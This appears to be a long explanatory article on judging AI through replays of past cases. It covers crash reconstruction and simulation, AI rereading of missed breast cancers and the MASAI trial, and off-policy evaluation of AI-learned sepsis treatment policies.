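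These results would be good enough for producing varied tests, which is the researchers' aim, but they are too weak to support a claim that an AI would have prevented a particular crash. A missing lane could remove the space the AI would have used to swerve, and a wrong starting position changes how early it can detect the other vehicle. Li and colleagues don't report whether the speeds and timings match measured ones. The obvious next test would be to compare them with readings from data recorders.

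They acknowledge that incomplete reports can lead to wrong scenes and that the AI models sometimes produce physically implausible ones. These errors can be easy to miss. In one of their examples, the system explains who was to blame at a junction and says that a southbound car approached from the south. Its verdict is still reasonable, but the same error in a reconstruction would put the car on the wrong side of the junction.

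### A realistic scene and a correct one

A scene can be realistic without accurately depicting any real event. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces CrashSim, a system designed to produce realistic crashes. An AI model picks out an interaction that could plausibly go wrong in a recording of ordinary city traffic. CrashSim then finds a similar crash in a small library of reconstructed ones and uses that crash's timing and relative movements to guide a traffic simulator. The researchers used it to create more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes.

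Peng and colleagues compared the simulated crashes with real ones on how hard drivers braked in the last four seconds, how long they took to react, which part of the car was hit, and the mix of crash types across 16 categories. CrashSim matched the real data more closely than two earlier methods, whose simulated drivers tended to keep accelerating into the collision.

This is better validation than counting collisions, but the system uses statistics on real crash types to choose what should go wrong, so some of its agreement with the real mix is built in. The scenes are also synthetic, so there is no record to check an individual scene against.

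Neural scene reconstruction can make the simulated images more realistic. Engineers train a model on the camera and laser recordings from a drive to generate views of the same street from slightly different positions. They commonly test it by holding back some of the recorded images and measuring how closely the generated ones match. This mostly tests positions near the original route. If the AI swerves, the model may have to generate a view that no camera recorded, such as the road behind a parked van. It could produce a convincing image of an empty road where a child had been standing, which would be a serious error.

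A plain simulation with grey boxes for cars can be more useful than a lifelike one if the boxes are in the right place at the right time. Lifelike images matter when the replay tests whether the AI would have recognised something from its cameras. Engineers then need to compare what the AI detects in real and generated images. Comparing the images by eye is unreliable, because a flaw that people would never notice might affect the software.

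### What the standards ask for

ISO/TR 21934, a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization, gives guidance on using simulation to estimate how a vehicle system affects safety, but sets no pass mark. P.E.A.R.S., the group to which Wimmer and colleagues belong, contributed to the report. Wimmer and colleagues explain that such a study should start with a precise question, including the type of crash, the region, the year and the measure of success. It then needs a baseline without the system and a matching set of simulations with it. P.E.A.R.S. has also run the same scenario through several simulation tools to see how much their results differ, which can reveal errors that repeated runs in a single tool would miss.

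The UN guidelines on testing automated driving address more directly whether a simulator can be trusted. They cover its capabilities and limits, how closely its results match real data, whether its code and calculations are sound, whether its users are properly trained, and whether it suits the purpose. Developers are expected to provide evidence on these points, including comparisons with physical tests.

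Suitability for the purpose is the hardest of these requirements for a crash replay to meet. A simulator that closely matches ordinary driving may be wrong about a car braking at the limit of its grip, and most validation data come from ordinary driving. Developers could stage some of the closest cases on a test track, with a soft dummy vehicle turning across the path of the real car. If the real car starts braking 0.3 seconds later than the simulated one, any crash that the AI avoided by less than 0.3 seconds in simulation might have happened in reality.

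## Missed cancers reread by AI, and the trial that followed

When an AI rereads an old mammogram, it works from the same stored image as the radiologists did, so the fourth premise, a faithful reconstruction, very nearly holds. The exception is that radiologists sometimes know a little more than the image shows, for instance that a woman has noticed a lump. Screening therefore offers the clearest test of the fifth premise. A mark on an image helps a woman only if a radiologist takes it seriously and calls her back, and if the follow-up tests then find the cancer.

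The failures in these replays are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after radiologists have read a screening mammogram as normal and before the next one is due. They tend to be more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds. Not all of them are mistakes, since the tumour may have been invisible or absent at the screening.

### 429 cancers in southern Sweden

Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system called Transpara on the last normal mammograms of 429 women. Doctors in southern Sweden had diagnosed all of them with an interval cancer between 2013 and 2017. (ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, is among the authors' affiliations.)

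Transpara marks suspicious areas and gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, scaled so that about a tenth of all screened women get each score. Two radiologists, with 7 and 47 years of experience, reviewed the same images and judged whether the cancer was visible and whether the AI had marked the right place.

| Condition | Interval cancers left | Share of all 429 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gave its top score | 143 | 33.3% |
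| The cancer was also visible in hindsight | 96 | 22.4% |
| The AI had also marked the right place | 83 | 19.3% |

The visibility filter is there because radiologists decide whether to call a woman back, and they probably won't if they see nothing at the spot the AI marked. The reviewers could find no sign of the cancer in 260 of the 429 mammograms. In another 113 they saw "minimal signs", too subtle to count as a miss, and in 56 they thought the original readers had missed or misread the cancer.

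Location matters because the AI can give a high score for the wrong reason. If it has marked a harmless spot, the follow-up tests may focus on healthy tissue. Lång and colleagues reported a potential reduction of 19.3%, but without these two filters they could have reported that the AI caught a third of the missed cancers.

Even that figure assumes recalling every woman with the top score, or about 10% of those screened, when the usual recall rate is about 3%. About 44 in every 1,000 women with the top score have cancer, so more than 95% of them would have further tests despite not having cancer. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation at two stricter thresholds. The last two columns below apply their results to 100,000 women, of whom about 200 would normally have an interval cancer.

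| Share of women the AI flags | Potential reduction | Cancers caught earlier per 100,000 women | Flagged examinations for each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.3% | 39 | 260 |
| 4% | 11.2% | 22 | 180 |
| 1% | 4.7% | 9 | 110 |

Some of the other flagged women have cancers that radiologists find anyway, but most are healthy, so a radiologist who trusted every flag would do a lot of harm. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists to weigh the AI's marks rather than recall everyone with a top score. They also warned that a correct mark does not always lead to a recall, or a recall to a diagnosis.

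The results for the women with the worst outcomes are a reason to take even a modest reduction seriously. Of the 35 who had died of their cancer or whose cancer had spread to other organs, the AI had given 8 (23%) the top score and marked a visible tumour in the right place. With so few women, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 39%.

### The MASAI trial

Lång then led a randomised trial, MASAI, in the same part of Sweden with a later version of Transpara. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score, and two radiologists read those with the top score while only one read the rest. The radiologists in this group could see the scores and, for scores of 8 or more, the AI's marks.

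Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the main results, after two years of follow-up, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The counts come from the Lancet's press release, which ecancer reproduced in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
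|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The press release presents this as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The groups differed by 11 cancers, and chance alone typically produces a difference of about 13 between counts of this size. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, rightly calls the reduction nonsignificant. MASAI was designed to rule out a rise of more than 20%, and it narrowly did.

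The three forecasts from the replay correspond to ratios of 0.81, 0.89 and 0.95. The trial's interval includes all three, but it also includes 1, which would mean no effect. The trial's ratio of 0.88 almost equals the middle forecast, but with this much noise the match is very weak evidence.

A trial that could tell a forecast from no effect would have to be much larger. If C is the interval cancer rate in the control group and T is the rate with AI, the number of women needed in each group is roughly

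n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (C + T) / (C − T)²

with the same confidence and power as in the earlier calculation for road deaths. With C at 1.76 per 1,000, detecting a 19.3% reduction takes about 170,000 women in each group, more than three times as many as MASAI had. Detecting an 11.2% reduction takes about 530,000.

Another difference is that the replay added the AI to readings already done by two radiologists, whereas in the trial the AI also replaced many second readings. In a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, 2023), 92% of the women in the AI group had scores of 1 to 9 and so had a single reader.

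An earlier meta-analysis, cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, found that a second reader detects an extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. If all of those became interval cancers, dropping the second reader for everyone would raise the control group's interval cancer rate by a quarter. The real loss in MASAI must have been smaller, because the women most likely to have cancer kept both readers. Some of the benefit of the AI's marks probably offset this loss, so the trial may understate what the marks would add to full double reading. The trial is better evidence about the policy that a hospital short of radiologists would adopt. That policy cut the number of readings by 44% with no sign of more missed cancers.

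The clearest gain in MASAI was in sensitivity, but sensitivity can rise without any fall in interval cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even if the interval cancer rate had been the same in both groups, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to about 78.4%, two-thirds of the improvement.

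Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may well help, but others might never have caused trouble. In the safety analysis, 60 cancers in the AI group and 38 in the control group were in situ, the earliest stage, and some of these never progress. The expert panel is more optimistic, because most of the additional cancers in the trial were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. A replay of interval cancers can't show whether finding the extra cancers helps, because it wouldn't include any of these women.

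### Whether radiologists act on a mark

In MASAI's safety analysis, the AI gave 2,875 women the top score, and radiologists recalled 416 of them (14%). The AI labeled 490 examinations, roughly the top 1%, as extra high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 189 (39%), of whom 136 had cancer.

The radiologists were probably right to clear most of the other 301. Follow-up was still too short to show how many later had an interval cancer. But a replay that counts every visible, correctly marked cancer as a success assumes radiologists would pick out the few women with those cancers from the many with similar scores.

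In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) followed 24,427 women at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore after a single radiologist had read each mammogram with output from the AI tool Transpara on the screen. They mainly studied women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips (small markers that doctors leave in the breast), but they traced missed cancers in the whole group and found 18. The AI had given 8 of these examinations a low score and had marked the wrong part of the breast in 7 others. In the remaining 3, it had marked the cancer, but the radiologist had still read the examination as normal.

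All three had an intermediate score, which the AI also gave to about 35% of the women without cancer, so a radiologist might understandably disregard it. Ambinder and colleagues conclude that replays may overstate AI's benefit by assuming that a mark would lead to a recall.

That seems right, but the 3 in 18 figure covers only the cancers left after the AI had already helped, so it is not the AI's success rate on missed cancers. A woman was not counted among the 18 if a mark prompted a radiologist to recall her and tests found her cancer. The figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 39%. Doctors found 9 of the 18 through extra MRI scans of high-risk women, so some may never have been visible on a mammogram.

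Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on how much the marks help a single reader. An earlier analysis by the Johns Hopkins group found no significant improvement in cancer detection after the hospital introduced the AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that detection in Korea's national programme rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women with AI support, with no significant change in recalls.

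Sometimes the radiologists had already noticed something suspicious. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) replayed 119 interval cancers from eastern Switzerland with a different system, ProFound AI. The system gave 30 of them a score of at least 50 out of 100. Radiologists had discussed more than half of those 30 at a consensus meeting during the original screening. In 16 of the 119 cases, they had ordered further tests, sometimes including a biopsy, without finding the cancer. A mark from the AI would have added little for these women, because the radiologists had misjudged what they saw or the tests had missed the cancer.

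### Why newer replays disagree

The highest figures come from replays of tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a 2025 study led by Manisha Bahl at Massachusetts General Hospital, in which an AI made by Lunit marked the right place in 73 of 224 interval cancers. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent version of Transpara marked the right place in 16 of 46 cases from Bergen, Norway.

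These figures are close to the one third of cases that the AI gave its top score in southern Sweden, before the reviewers had checked visibility or location. Applying the same conditions to each study removes much of the disagreement. An earlier Norwegian replay helps because its reviewers sorted the cancers into fine categories. In Koch, Larsen and colleagues' *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* (2024), Transpara gave its top score to 122 of 305 interval cancers, and four radiologists examined 120 of them.

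| Replay | Right place marked | And any sign visible in hindsight | And a significant sign visible | And a clear miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lång and colleagues, 429 cases | not given | 19% | not given | not given |
| Koch and colleagues, 305 cases | 30% | 18% | 8% | 4% |
| RSNA (Bahl), 224 cases | 33% | not given | not given | not given |
| Moshina and colleagues, 46 cases | 35% | 33% | 22% | 11% |

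The two larger Scandinavian replays give nearly the same result, 19% and 18%, under the condition that Lång and colleagues used. In the Norwegian study, the result falls from 30% to 4% as the definition of a preventable miss gets stricter, even though the images, the software and its marks stay the same.

The Bergen results are higher in every column where both Norwegian studies have a figure. They include marks on examinations scored 8, 9 or 10, a range that covers about 30% of screened women. When only examinations scored 10 are counted, the AI marked the right place in 11 of the 46 cases (24%). The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for 16 of 46 runs from 23% to 49%.

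Better software doesn't seem to explain the difference. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. A developer could accurately report the improvement on cancers found at screening and still leave readers thinking that the AI had become better at catching what people miss.

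Requiring the AI to mark the right location also matters more for missed cancers than for ordinary ones. In the Norwegian replay, the AI marked the right place in all 126 screen-detected cancers that reviewers checked, but in only 78% of the top-scored interval cancers. An American replay of 148 interval cancers, Yu, Hoyt and colleagues' *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025), found a wider gap between high scores and correct locations. Transpara gave a score of 8 or more to about 90% of the examinations that radiologists had plainly misread, but it marked the right place in only 35% to 68% of visible cancers, depending on the type.

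Human readers, like the AI, should have to locate a cancer to get credit for detecting it. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes a test in which British readers and an AI examined the same images. With this requirement, the AI's sensitivity fell from 88.7% to 87.5%, and the readers' average fell from 87.5% to 83.2%.

A set of missed cancers contains no healthy women, so it can't show how often an AI flags women without cancer. Bahl's team also included cancer-free women. The AI flagged about 14% of 333 examinations of cancer-free women whom radiologists had not recalled, which is too many for it to decide recalls by itself at that setting. At Johns Hopkins, Transpara placed 2.7% of cancer-free women with no surgery or clips in its highest risk category, compared with about 6% of those who had either. It had marked some scars and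 clips as suspicious.

### Knowing that there was a cancer

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know what it was. The reviewers in southern Sweden knew that every mammogram belonged to a woman with cancer. They tried to limit the effect by looking at the screening image first and then at the later one that showed the tumour, but they still knew there was something to find. This affects the replay's result because a cancer counted as preventable only if the reviewers could see it.

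Godden, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammographic interval cancer review*, checked how radiologists at a British centre later judged mammograms they had themselves passed as normal. These mammograms showed cancers that the review had classed as visible, at least with hindsight. In 53 of 85 instances, the reader who had passed the mammogram now said the woman should have been recalled.

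Hindsight probably explains much of this change, and regression to the mean some of the rest. To separate the two effects, the centre would have to mix the old images into a normal day's work without telling anyone.

*The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) describes a pilot study that compared informed reviewers with radiologists who had read the same images in routine screening. The informed reviewers called some of the cancers suspicious more often. The method of review can greatly change how many cancers are counted as missed. Moshina and colleagues cite a systematic review in which the share of interval cancers that radiologists had missed through error ranged from 4% to 40% across studies.

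In the Swiss study, three experienced radiologists reviewed 242 interval cancers mixed with 90 normal mammograms, without knowing which were which. This is fairer than an informed review, but nearly three-quarters of the mammograms came from women with cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening.

It also gives a rough rerun baseline, which few replays have. The AI could read the images for only 119 of the 242 cancers, because older machines had produced the rest. Of those 119, the radiologists recommended further tests for 37 (31%), and the AI gave 30 (25%) a score of 50 or more. It also gives about 13% of women without breast cancer a score that high. So the radiologists picked out at least as many of the missed cancers as the AI did. Having three radiologists read the images and meet costs far more than running a program, and the panel expected to find cancers.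 But these figures suggest that another human reading could have caught much of what the AI caught.

### Acting on the score without a visible sign

A clinic can reduce its dependence on the fifth premise by deciding in advance what happens after a flag. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, examinations above a set AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had picked them out. Radiologists at the meeting had to consider the flag, though they could still dismiss it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this procedure outperformed conventional reading.

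*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial of 1,315 women whose mammograms radiologists had read as normal but whom an AI had rated as high risk. One group had an MRI scan and the other did not. The researchers counted a failure of early detection if a woman had an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm, or cancer in her lymph nodes. Over 27 months, the failure rate was 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without.

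MRI examines the whole breast, so it can find a cancer that nobody can see on the mammogram, even if the AI hasn't marked the right place. The two filters that cut the southern Swedish result from 33% to 19% therefore don't apply. The rates rest on only about 20 women in total, but a fivefold difference is hard to attribute to chance. The difference shows the value of the AI's score combined with an MRI scan, which is far more sensitive and more expensive than rereading a mammogram.

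In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Lång told Allegretto that the MASAI team is now running the trial's AI on the control group's mammograms. This will be a replay inside a randomised trial, with the same software, clinics and years as the AI group. It can show how many of the control group's 93 interval cancers the AI would have marked. The team is also reviewing the trial's interval cancers to see which were visible. In the AI group, where radiologists could see the AI's marks, that review could show how many of the 82 interval cancers the AI had marked but a radiologist had cleared.

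## Treatment decisions whose outcomes nobody observed

An AI's reading of a mammogram doesn't change the mammogram, but a drug changes the patient. Suppose a doctor gave a patient a litre of fluid and the patient died. Years later, an AI reads the file and recommends half a litre and a drug to raise the blood pressure. Nobody observed the result of the AI's treatment, because the patient received the doctor's instead.

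Engineers who replay crashes calculate the unobserved outcome from the physics of braking and a simple assumption about the other driver, such as that the driver never reacts. Medicine has no equally reliable way to calculate how a very ill patient will respond to a drug, so researchers estimate the missing outcome from other patients. Much of this work concerns sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels, but they vary widely in how much of each they give.

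### Pearl's three steps for one patient

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, answers "what would have happened" questions in three steps:

1. Infer the unseen circumstances from what happened.
2. Change the action.
3. Predict the new outcome, keeping the circumstances the same.

In an invented example, 60 of every 100 patients survive on the dose doctors usually give, and 80 survive on the dose an AI recommends. We can assume that each patient has an unseen frailty, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that patients survive the doctor's dose if their frailty is below 0.6 and the AI's dose if it is below 0.8.

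One patient received the doctor's dose and died, so the patient's frailty must have been between 0.6 and 1. On the AI's dose, the patient would have survived if their frailty was between 0.6 and 0.8. That is half of the possible range, so the AI's dose would have saved this patient with a probability of 50%. A new patient would have an 80% chance of surviving on that dose, but this patient's chance is lower because their death is evidence that they were frailer than most.

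The 50% figure assumes that a patient's outcome under either dose depends on the same frailty. The AI's dose might instead save every patient who would die on the doctor's dose, but kill some who would have survived it.

| Of every 100 patients | One frailty for both doses | The AI's dose also harms some |
|---|---|---|
| Survive on either dose | 60 | 40 |
| Survive only on the AI's dose | 20 | 40 |
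| Survive only on the doctor's dose | 0 | 20 |
| Die on either dose | 20 | 0 |
| Share of the doctor's deaths that the AI prevents | 50% | 100% |

Both models predict that, of 100 patients, 60 would survive on the doctor's dose and 80 on the AI's. Even a very large randomised trial couldn't show which model is right, because each patient receives only one dose. Whether a particular patient would have survived on the other dose is non-identifiable, meaning that the data fit more than one answer. If researchers replayed only the deaths, the AI could score 50% under one model and 100% under the other, although it saves a net 20 lives per 100 patients in both.

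Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, explain that researchers can settle the matter by assuming monotonicity, which here means that the treatment with the better average result never kills anyone who would have survived on the other. The assumption is plausible for some treatments but doubtful for fluids and vasopressors, since the wrong dose of either can injure a patient.

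### Counting the patients whose doctors agreed with the AI

The average result is easier to estimate. Off-policy evaluation uses data from people who followed other decision rules to estimate how a new rule (a "policy") would perform. In importance weighting, the most common method, researchers find the patients whose doctors did what the AI would have done, then give those patients extra weight to represent everyone else.

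Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, set out the calculation. For each patient, the weight is a product over all the treatment decisions:

w = ∏ A(aₜ | sₜ) / D(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the patient's condition at decision t and aₜ is the treatment the patient received. A is the probability that the AI would choose that treatment in that condition, and D is the probability that doctors would. The estimated value of the AI's policy is then

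V = (1/N) × Σ wR

where N is the number of patients and R is each patient's outcome, such as +100 for survival and −100 for death. In a common variant, weighted importance sampling, researchers divide by the sum of the weights instead of N. This makes the estimate steadier but can bias it.

If the AI recommends exactly one dose at each decision, A is 1 for that dose and 0 for every other, so one disagreement reduces a patient's weight to zero. Suppose doctors agree with the AI 60% of the time and a stay involves 13 decisions. The chance of agreeing on all of them is 0.6¹³, or about one in 770, so each patient whose doctors always agreed has to represent about 770 patients. The table applies this to 3,855 patients, the number in Gottesman and colleagues' test data.

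| Agreement at each decision | Agreement on all 13 | Patients who count |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 980 |
| 80% | 5.5% | 212 |
| 70% | 1.0% | 37 |
| 60% | 0.13% | 5 |

In one evaluation of a sepsis policy that an AI had learned, only 25 of the 3,855 patients counted toward the estimate. If 5 of those 25 had died, the 95% confidence interval for mortality would run from 7% to 41%. The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging about 15 hours, compared with 52 hours for patients in general. Even for a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common treatment, only 167 patients counted.

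### The AI Clinician

The best-known test of this kind is Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. The researchers trained their system on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a teaching hospital in Boston. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 states, using 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results. They sorted treatments into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, with five levels of each.

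The researchers used the records to calculate how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each treatment. The program searched the resulting simplified model of intensive care for the treatments with the best expected survival at 90 days. Learning a policy from rewards, in this case survival, is called reinforcement learning. The researchers built 500 versions and chose the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit.

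They then used weighted importance sampling to evaluate that version on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals. On a scale from −100 to +100, its median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. If we ignore any discount for time, these values correspond to mortality of about 8% and 22%. The conversion is rough, since actual hospital mortality was 16.4%, but the implied benefit is very large. Komorowski and colleagues note that all attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had failed.

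They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to the AI's recommendation, and rose as doses moved further from it in either direction. Doctors came close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time and the recommended fluid dose 36% of the time. The AI generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

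### Why agreement with the AI can look like good treatment

Doctors give sicker patients higher doses of vasopressors, and sicker patients die more often. Suppose 80 patients with mild sepsis receive no vasopressor and 8 die, while 20 with severe sepsis receive a high dose and 8 die. An AI that never recommends vasopressors agrees with the doctors on the 80 mild cases. Mortality is therefore 10% where the doctors agreed with the AI and 40% where they didn't, even if following the AI would have killed all 20 severe patients.

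Gottesman and colleagues tested for this effect with their own sepsis policy, trained on the same Boston database. They plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the actual one, and got the same U-shaped curve, lowest where the gap was zero. The same plots for random doses and for no treatment were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors all three curves were indistinguishable. Most of the recommended doses were so small on the scale of the graph that the gap nearly equaled the dose the patient had received. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal co-wrote both this paper and the AI Clinician paper.

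In the AI Clinician's own evaluation, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, wrote that this "does not pass the smell test". Gottesman and colleagues had found the same result with one of their estimators. Evaluating a no-drug policy gives weight only to patients who never received the drugs, and they were less ill to begin with.

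The AI Clinician's developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They accepted this explanation of the no-drug score but argued that it did not apply to their AI, which recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. Their argument answers the charge that the AI had learned to leave patients untreated, but it doesn't show that the patients given weight in the evaluation were typical. An AI can recommend plenty of drugs and still agree with doctors mainly in the easier cases.

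They also pointed out that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions matched the AI's recommendation, and offered this as evidence that the AI does not suggest treatments that doctors almost never use. But in the other 237 states, at most one decision in 20 matched. If a patient passed through three such states, the chance of agreement in all three would be at most about one in 8,000. A policy can therefore be reasonably cautious by this standard and still be nearly impossible to evaluate from the records.

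Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI was not graded on difficult cases. If it disagreed with the doctors about a dying patient, the death counted against the doctors but hardly affected the AI's score. Komorowski and colleagues replied that a disagreement reveals little about whether either decision was right, and that nothing indicated a bias towards the least sick patients. They are correct about disagreements, but this also means that most of the AI's new recommendations went untested.

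### Missing reasons and coarse records

Importance weighting also assumes that the record includes everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. A doctor might stop treatment because a dying patient has chosen comfort care. If the record omits this, the AI may learn to stop treatment for similar patients who want to live. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes sepsis systems that copy doctors in this way. Gottesman and colleagues warn that no statistical test can confirm that a database contains all the relevant factors, so researchers have to ask clinicians.

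The four-hour blocks can also hide the reason for a treatment. Vasopressors work almost immediately, so a patient's blood pressure might collapse and recover within one block. The summary could then show a normal pressure and a vasopressor, and the AI might learn to give the drug to people with normal pressure. Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system with one-hour blocks and showed a patient whose blood pressure was below the recommended level for much of 15 hours while their AI recommended no treatment.

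This was weak evidence against the original system, as Komorowski and colleagues pointed out, because the critics had trained a different model on only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and picked out one patient. But the developers agreed that four-hour time steps were coarse. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours and found that one- and two-hour steps did best overall.

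Other modelling choices also affect the results. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups with a standard program that starts from random positions. When they reran it from new positions, the resulting policy agreed with the original on only 26% of treatments. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. The data and the learning method had not changed, so at most one of these policies could be the best treatment plan. *Reinforcement Learning In Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination* reports more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset. The rankings there also depended on modelling choices, and random treatment sometimes came out ahead.

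Komorowski and colleagues checked their model of intensive care by simulating patients under the doctors' own policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with the actual 22.5%. Like rerunning a crash without the AI, this check can expose a bad model, but it doesn't test what happens once the AI departs from what people did. The researchers described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and said it needed prospective testing (tests on new patients).

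### Replaying patients to find a flaw

Oberst and Sontag use Pearl's steps to look for mistakes in an AI's policy. They tested this on simulated sepsis patients, because a simulator can show what another treatment would have done. The simulated doctors treated 1,000 patients, following a nearly ideal policy with a random action 5% of the time. The researchers then hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes, and trained an AI on the remaining data.

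The AI scored higher than the doctors under weighted importance sampling and in a simulation based on its own model of the disease. But when the researchers ran the AI in the original simulator, it did much worse than the doctors.

They next applied the three steps to each of the 1,000 patients. In about 10% of cases, the patient had died but the model predicted that the AI would most likely have saved them. One of these patients had dangerously low glucose at several points when the AI would have stopped treatment. The model predicted a quick discharge because its inputs did not include glucose. It had learned that patients usually go home if their other three vital signs are normal and treatment stops, but that pattern did not hold for this patient.

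Someone found the flaw by comparing the prediction with information the model lacked. The replay's average result was as over-optimistic as the other estimates, so the replay was useful for choosing which files a doctor should read. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) develops this approach by having clinicians review flagged patients alongside their medical notes.

An assumption partly determines which patients the method flags, for the same reason that the invented patient's chance could be 50% or 100%. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible outcomes.

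| Outcome | Original treatment | New treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |

Suppose a patient had outcome 2 under the original treatment. We can lay the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and represent the patient's unseen circumstances as a point on that line. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, outcome 2 covers the stretch from 0.25 to 0.5 under the original treatment, and outcome 3 covers it under the new one. If we swap the positions of outcomes 3 and 4, outcome 4 covers that stretch under the new treatment instead. Both orders reproduce every percentage in the table, but if outcome 3 is death and outcome 4 is recovery, the new treatment would kill this patient under the first order and cure them under the second.

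Oberst and Sontag narrow the choice with a rule they call counterfactual stability. A patient's outcome can change only to one whose probability has risen relative to that of the outcome that occurred. This rules out outcome 3, which became less likely while outcome 2's probability stayed the same. Their method, the Gumbel-Max model, satisfies the rule. It scores each outcome by adding a random number to the logarithm of its probability, and the outcome with the highest score happens. The replay changes the probabilities but keeps the patient's random numbers at values that would have produced the real outcome under the original probabilities.

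The rule is sensible, but no data can confirm it, so the method is suitable for deciding which cases to review but much less suitable for counting the lives an AI would have saved.

### Newer studies of past records

Researchers still use importance weighting to evaluate sepsis systems. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) applied it to 6,928 past patients held out of training. The paper's model can identify several plausible treatments for one decision. Gottesman and colleagues had recommended evaluating policies that allow more than one treatment, because more patients then have nonzero weight.

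*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) examined drug choices for 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. Importance weighting had an effective sample size of only about 94 patients (0.21%), so Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict how well a policy would do. At first the AI appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 on a scale where the full range of disability is worth about 1. That would be a tiny benefit for each patient, but the p-value of 0.0002 made it look reliable.

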